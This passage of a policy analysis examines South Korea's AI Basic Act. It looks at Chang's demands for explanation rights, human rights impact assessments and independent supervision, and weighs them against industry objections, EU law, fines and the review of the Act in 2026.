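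### Accuracy, secrecy and who should be responsible

Companies have long replied that transparency reduces accuracy. Chang recalls someone from Google saying at a 2019 conference in Seoul that anyone who wanted an accurate cancer diagnosis tool would have to give up transparency. The argument has some merit, since few patients would swap a model that finds tumours doctors miss for a worse one that they could understand.

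But most of what Chang asks for would not require a different model. A hospital can tell patients that it uses AI, how often the system makes mistakes, who checked the result and how to contest it, and the system will be just as accurate. The trade-off is a good argument against requiring a complete account of how the model reached its answer, but neither Article 3 in Korea nor Article 86 in the EU requires one.

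Trade secrets are a harder problem. The draft decree required operators of high-impact AI to name a person in charge, keep records for five years, and publish the main points of their risk management and their methods of explanation, though they could leave out trade secrets. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, wanted the ministry to drop or greatly reduce the duty to publish, and to let companies also withhold commercially sensitive and security-related information. It accepted that regulators could inspect the documents in confidence. This is close to what Chang proposes for source code, so the two sides mainly disagree about what the public should see. CCIA's exception looks too broad, because a company can call much of its operations commercially sensitive.

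The Washington think tank ITIF objects to the paperwork itself. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes that the ministry responsible for each sector set measurable outcomes and that a national standards institute design tests for them. Such tests could usefully show how often a hiring system makes mistakes, but they would not tell an applicant why she failed. An investigator would also still need records if a system passed the tests and then went wrong in use.

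Industry partly agrees with Chang on how to divide responsibility. Under one clause of the draft decree, a company that built a service on someone else's high-impact system would count as having met its duties if the developer had taken all or some of the required measures and the company had not significantly changed what the system did. BSA asked the ministry to delete the clause, arguing that the developer cannot provide human oversight on the company's behalf because only the company that puts a system into service knows the setting.

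CCIA wanted the main duties to fall on deployers. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who ultimately receives the service, not an organisation that builds AI into its own services. Under that definition, a hospital might no longer count as just a user.

These associations have an obvious interest, since many of their members develop AI and would have fewer duties themselves. CCIA's own redraft of the decree even keeps the clause that BSA wanted to delete. Chang's allies want duties for both developers and deployers. Still, if the industry itself thinks the organisation closest to the people affected is best placed to manage the risk, it is hard to defend exempting a hospital because it only uses the technology.

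### A law for each field

Chang does not expect the AI Basic Act to solve this. She wants special laws for fields such as health and work, because the ministries in charge of them need a legal basis to supervise AI. She cites a report by the UN's International Labour Organization, which found that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, works poorly in employment because privacy regulators do not understand the field well enough.

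Chang's model is the EU Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. The GDPR leaves it to individuals to defend their data, while the directive also lets unions and other representatives obtain information and intervene. Drivers for Uber and Ola had sued over the scores and jobs that the companies' algorithms gave them. According to Chang, they could rely on the GDPR's article on automated decisions only where Ola had decided without any human involvement. Otherwise they had a weaker right of access, which did not get them an explanation. The directive drops the requirement that a decision be fully automated, so workers can also ask about decisions that an automated system only supported. A similar rule for hiring would cover decisions in which a recruiter approves a grade given by an automated system.

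Judges can also close some of this gap. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Korean courts might read Article 37-2 the same way, though they are not required to.

Collective rights also help with the problem of refusal, because a union can negotiate over the whole system, while one call-centre agent who opts out changes very little. This works less well for job applicants and patients, who rarely have anyone to bargain for them. There is little experience with the directive so far, since EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

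Yang agrees that the AI Basic Act offers too little in particular fields. But because the Act is so new, Yang thinks it is more realistic for now to put rules for each field into the decree and guidelines, and to consult the welfare ministry on social security. This would be quicker than passing several new laws, but it would leave much of the protection in non-binding guidelines.

Lawmakers have begun to propose more general rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections* (2026) records a bill of 20 July that would add human rights and anti-discrimination standards to the Act. On 2 September, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers introduced a bill that comes closer to what Chang wants. This special act on public services, citizens' rights and what its sponsors call an "AI basic society" would set principles for using AI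 in fields such as medicine, education, finance, work and welfare. *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (김, 2026) reports that the bill would let people demand an explanation of an AI judgment, object to it, have it reviewed and seek a remedy for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and could order corrections.

In August, Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party introduced a bill with a similar name about the economic shock of AI. It would create a right to retraining and a levy to help pay for the transition, according to 이 (2026), *AI 전환 충격 선제 대응한다…이해민, 'AI 기본사회법' 발의*.

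Cha's bill would supply much of the procedure that Article 3 lacks. As 김 describes it, the right to an explanation covers AI judgments in general, so the applicant with a B might be able to use it even if a recruiter had signed the rejection. But the bill's main rights do not include a right to refuse. The rights belong to 국민 (citizens), which could exclude foreigners, whose faces made up most of the airport data. It is also unclear whether private hospitals and employers would have to give explanations, or only public bodies. There is no sign that the Assembly had voted on the bill by early December 2026.

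## Human rights impact assessments and independent supervision

A right to an explanation helps people after an AI system has been used to judge them. Chang also wants risky systems to undergo a human rights impact assessment before anyone uses them on people. The AI Basic Act contains a weak version of this assessment.

Korea already had some experience with human rights impact assessments. Under President Moon Jae-in, the Human Rights Commission got the finance ministry to include human rights when it grades public institutions, and state-owned companies began assessing their own effects on human rights without any law requiring it. Chang told Kim that her institute saw Europeans trying such assessments for AI and suggested that the Commission apply its experience there too. The Commission's AI guidelines of May 2022 already called for these assessments, as reported in Asia Economy's *Human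 Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*. In May 2024, the Commission published a tool for conducting them. Chang and colleagues welcomed the tool but wrote that the science ministry was ignoring it. The ministry released its own guideline on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### How the ministry's assessment works

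The ministry's *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (AI Impact Assessment Guideline, 2026) divides an impact assessment into three stages. A company first checks whether its system counts as high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to reply. The company then describes the product, including its purpose, the people it will affect, and whether users can switch off the AI or contest a result.

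In the main stage, the company lists everyone the system might affect, directly or indirectly. It works out how the system operates, from collecting data to making decisions, and imagines ways each part could hurt someone, even unlikely ones. It matches these scenarios to constitutional rights, judges how likely each harm is, and keeps the most relevant scenarios. The last stage covers improvements, record-keeping and publication of the results.

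In one worked example, a hospital's emergency department uses a model trained on biased data. The model uses homelessness to judge how urgent a patient's case is, and recommends an alcohol programme. The patient is treated late, which could endanger his life. The system may also disadvantage other vulnerable patients and make it harder for doctors to use their own judgement.

The method is sensible, but no company has to use it. Article 35 of the Act only requires an operator to "make efforts" to assess a high-impact product's effect on basic rights before offering it. A company may do the assessment itself or hire someone else. The guideline recommends a new assessment after a major change, but leaves the decision to the company. The main incentive is that public bodies must give preference to high-impact products that have been assessed.

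In the EU, the equivalent assessment under Article 27 is compulsory for the limited group of deployers described earlier, though the Omnibus has postponed it. Those deployers must also report the results to a market surveillance authority, which Article 35 does not require. The EU had not yet published its official template when the Korean ministry wrote its guideline, although researchers had begun to propose methods, such as the one in *HH4AI* (Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues, 2025).

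The two laws also assign the assessment to different parties. In Korea, a company that sells software for grading pupils is supposed to assess its effects on them, but the school that uses it is not. In the EU, the deployer is responsible for the assessment. The vendor knows the software better, but it cannot know every school or hospital that will buy it. According to the guideline, the same kind of pattern recognition carries different risks in different settings. In intensive care it might miss a patient's deterioration, while in a medical chatbot the main danger might be a leak of private data. Ideally both parties would assess the system, which fits the groups' demand for separate duties for developers and deployers.

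### What would make an assessment real

Chang's first condition is that affected people take part. She told Kim about an official who had worked on a local scheme to distribute care robots. The official thought the robots would not understand the strong dialects of old people in the countryside, but could not criticise the project publicly. The old people could have pointed out the problem in a few minutes if anyone had asked.

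The draft decree listed seven things an assessment must cover. They included identifying the people a system may affect, but not consulting them. For the main stage, the ministry's guideline suggests interviewing developers and operators and getting help from lawyers and other outside experts. A company could follow these suggestions without speaking to any patients. EU law does not fully meet Chang's condition either. The preamble to the EU AI Act says only that deployers could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups.

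She also wants organisations to respond to objections by recording which criticisms they accepted and what they did about them. The Korean draft decree required measures to prevent, reduce and repair harm, and a plan for any improvements the assessment showed to be necessary. But a company that consulted nobody outside would only have to address the problems it had identified itself.

Chang's third condition concerns which rights the assessments cover. In January she said the ministry's draft rules covered only discrimination and liberties such as data protection. She suspected that the ministry knew little about social rights, such as the rights to work and health, because other ministries handle them. Her description of the draft is partly wrong, because the decree, as quoted in the guideline, simply required companies to identify the types of basic rights at stake. The guideline's list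 includes health and the freedom to choose and practise an occupation, along with life, property, expression and assembly.

However, the list treats these as liberties. It describes health as a right not to suffer physical harm, which is narrower than a right to decent care. It leaves out social security and the rights to form a union and bargain collectively. Companies can add other rights, but many will probably work from the list they are given.

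The gap in social security could matter a great deal. Serbia introduced an automated system for deciding welfare claims in 2022, and one woman lost her benefits because it counted about 170 euros in donations for her daughter's funeral as regular income. Chang and colleagues cite this case as a warning for Korea. In July 2024, the Korean welfare ministry began using AI to make the first call to households it suspects are in crisis, and it extended this nationwide that November.

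The guideline also has companies leave out human dignity, on the ground that it only supplements more specific rights. That makes some sense to a constitutional lawyer, but it would make it harder to record Chang's complaint that call-centre AI dehumanises workers. The guideline covers only constitutional rights, while the Commission's statute defines human rights more broadly, to include those in treaties that Korea has joined. Chang uses the wider term deliberately, because Korean law does not yet recognise some of the rights she wants for affected persons. When the Assembly shortened "human rights impact assessment" to "impact assessment", it therefore dropped a term that could cover those rights.

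### One ministry with two jobs

Chang does not trust the science ministry to run these assessments or to supervise the Act. She accepts that it is good at security and technical safety, but its main job is to promote advanced industries. A strict ruling against a Korean company could damage the industry the ministry is trying to build.

Her evidence for this is uneven. She told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that nobody consulted the Human Rights Commission about the assessments, and that the ministry and its agencies review them internally, without transparency. Yet the Commission did make recommendations on the draft decree in late 2025, and fifteen groups then urged the government to accept them. Her point that the Commission has no part in running the system is stronger. The guideline assigns the support work to the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research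 institute for communications policy. According to Chang, the ministry also controls the budget and staff.

Chang criticises the make-up of the National AI Strategy Committee, which has real power. When it recommends a change to a law or policy, the responsible ministry must plan how to carry it out. Its subcommittees also review the government's AI budget, which ITIF put at 10.1 trillion won for 2026, three times the 2025 figure. One of the eight subcommittees deals with society, and deputy ministers from across the government discussed the draft Action Plan, so social ministries had some way to be heard. Chang acknowledges that the welfare ministry submitted comments, but says such consultation is often little more than a formality and that labour unions had no part in discussions of AI and work. When Hyundai's workers objected to plans for humanoid robots in its factories, President Lee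 Jae-myung publicly criticised their union.

MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026) reports that 17 civil-society groups also criticized the draft plan in January 2026. They said it lacked democratic governance and proper means of redress, and warned about a larger role for the National Intelligence Service. The final version, adopted in February, had 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. The Action Plan names both the committee and the science ministry as its publishers, which fits Chang's view that the ministry is in charge. Yang wants representatives of the different groups in the social security system to sit on the committee.

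The data-centre law is weaker evidence about the ministry, because the Assembly left out the environment committee. The episode supports Chang's broader claim that people focused on industry make AI policy among themselves. But an independent AI regulator could not have changed how the Assembly assigns its bills.

### What an independent supervisor might look like

The demand for independent supervision has taken several forms, none of them a full design. The declaration by 120 groups in 2021 called for a national system of supervision, which a ministry could in principle run. In 2024, civic groups doubted that the science ministry was fit to be the main authority, given its bias towards industry. That October, the four groups' joint opinion went furthest by asking for an independent authority. In a January 2026 interview, Chang made a narrower proposal of her own, saying that the Human Rights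 Commission must take part in impact assessments. In a June interview, she called for a change in how Korea governs AI policy as a whole. She did not say in either interview who would appoint a new regulator's members, what it could investigate, or whether it could impose fines.

These details matter because Korea's existing bodies do not inspire much confidence. Even an independent regulator can read the law narrowly or side with the government. The Human Rights Commission can only make recommendations, and it dismissed the complaint over Lee Luda because a chatbot is not human. The privacy regulator is separate from the science ministry and can impose fines, but it found the airport project generally legitimate.

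Giving the Commission access to companies' documents would be a modest first step. Article 77 of the EU AI Act gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation kept under the Act. With a similar power, the Commission could check impact assessments and publish its findings, while another authority handled orders and fines. This would not require a new agency, but the Commission would need staff who understand the technology.

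ITIF also objects to the concentration of power, but for different reasons. It thinks the national committee should keep setting strategy but lose its authority to direct regulatory change, because the health ministry understands medical AI better and the financial regulator understands algorithmic trading better. This is close to Chang's case for separate laws on health and work. However, ITIF would leave the science ministry with a large role and wants fewer compulsory duties overall.

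### Investigations, fines and the grace period

The ministry can demand documents and inspect a company's premises to investigate a suspected breach. A company can face a fine of up to 30 million won on three grounds: ignoring a correction order, failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, and, for foreign companies, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea.

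A company that manages a high-impact system badly therefore pays nothing if it obeys the order. Impact assessments are even harder to enforce. If a company says it made efforts but did not complete an assessment, it is unclear what the ministry could order it to correct.

Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, argues that Korea's maximum fine would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. She compares it with the EU's maximum of 35 million euros, which applies to banned practices. The EU limit for most other breaches is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is still far above Korea's. Korea's fine could also cost a company less than making the correction.

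The ministry has several reasons for the grace period on fines, which will last until at least January 2027. Companies complained that they had too little time and that terms like "high-impact" were vague. One lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029, and the EU was having trouble with its own timetable. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. The Act's duties apply to companies of every size, including small firms that may have no lawyer on staff.

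The start-ups have a fair complaint, and the government caused part of the problem. According to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*, a senior ministry official said in early 2025 that the ministry had chosen to pass the law first and fill in the details later because AI was developing so fast. The ministry then missed its June deadline for the draft decree and published it in September, less than five months before the Act took effect. Some delay in fining companies was therefore reasonable. A long extension is harder to justify for large companies with legal departments, and the ministry could end their grace period first.

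ITIF supports a grace period too, but this would not resolve its main objection to the Act. It argues that risk documents and impact assessments show whether a company followed the right steps, but little about whether its system is safe or fair in use. Companies could fill in forms without improving anything, and regulators might lack the expertise to test the systems themselves. Besides outcome tests, ITIF wants Korea's AI Safety Institute to evaluate systems after their release, track failures and publish the results.

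This is a good criticism of the Korean assessment as it stands, and Chang also worries that assessments could become a formality. But outcome tests depend on someone choosing what to measure. A triage system could do well on average and still fail homeless patients, and a tester might never check their results separately. An assessment that included people who work with homeless patients would be more likely to raise this possibility, and the institute could then test for it. Replacing assessments with tests would remove that input. The industry's case against the assessment duty is also weaker than its case against vague definitions, because Article 35 requires so little. CCIA still listed the assessment requirements among its serious concerns about the draft decree.

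### The changes of 2026

On 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect, the Assembly passed an amendment that gives "AI-vulnerable groups" a say in policy. This provision came into force on 21 July 2026. The groups include disabled people, people over 65 and welfare recipients, as well as the job-seekers and others mentioned earlier. The provision is the closest the Act comes to the democratic participation that Chang wants, but it covers only general policy. It doesn't, for example, give patients a say in the assessment of a system that their hospital is about to buy.

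The same amendment requires public bodies to give preference to AI products when they buy goods and services, and lets the industry's own association certify that a product uses AI, according to Shin & Kim. The association does not have to check whether the product respects people's rights.

In August the government published national ethics principles for AI, based on human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. The preamble acknowledges worries about jobs and the weakening of human autonomy. Under one principle, organisations should explain how they use AI, its limits and the criteria for its decisions, particularly where it affects people's rights or opportunities. Chang has asked for much the same, but these principles are not binding. Choi Kyoung-jin, a specialist in AI law at Gachon University, pointed out that nobody faces sanctions for ignoring them. According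 to Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, an industry official thought they would have little practical effect because companies obviously had to do these things anyway. If so, making at least some of them compulsory should not cost companies much.

The ministry's review of the Act may matter more. In late March it set up a study group of about 50 people with three divisions, one each for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. A smaller working group began turning their ideas into draft articles in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). It includes people at the level of division head and experts on legislation, so civil society appears to be involved in the drafting as well as the discussion. This is a clear improvement on the two subcommittee meetings that produced the original Act. The article does not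 list the members, so it is unclear whether Chang's institute is among them.

The ministry still controls the process. The working group is run by the National Information Society Agency, a public body that works for the government on digital policy. The ministry planned to consult other agencies and pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026. Where the divisions disagree sharply, the group may draft two or more versions of an article. That could keep a civil-society proposal from being dropped in a compromise, but the ministry would probably have the first say on which version to put forward.
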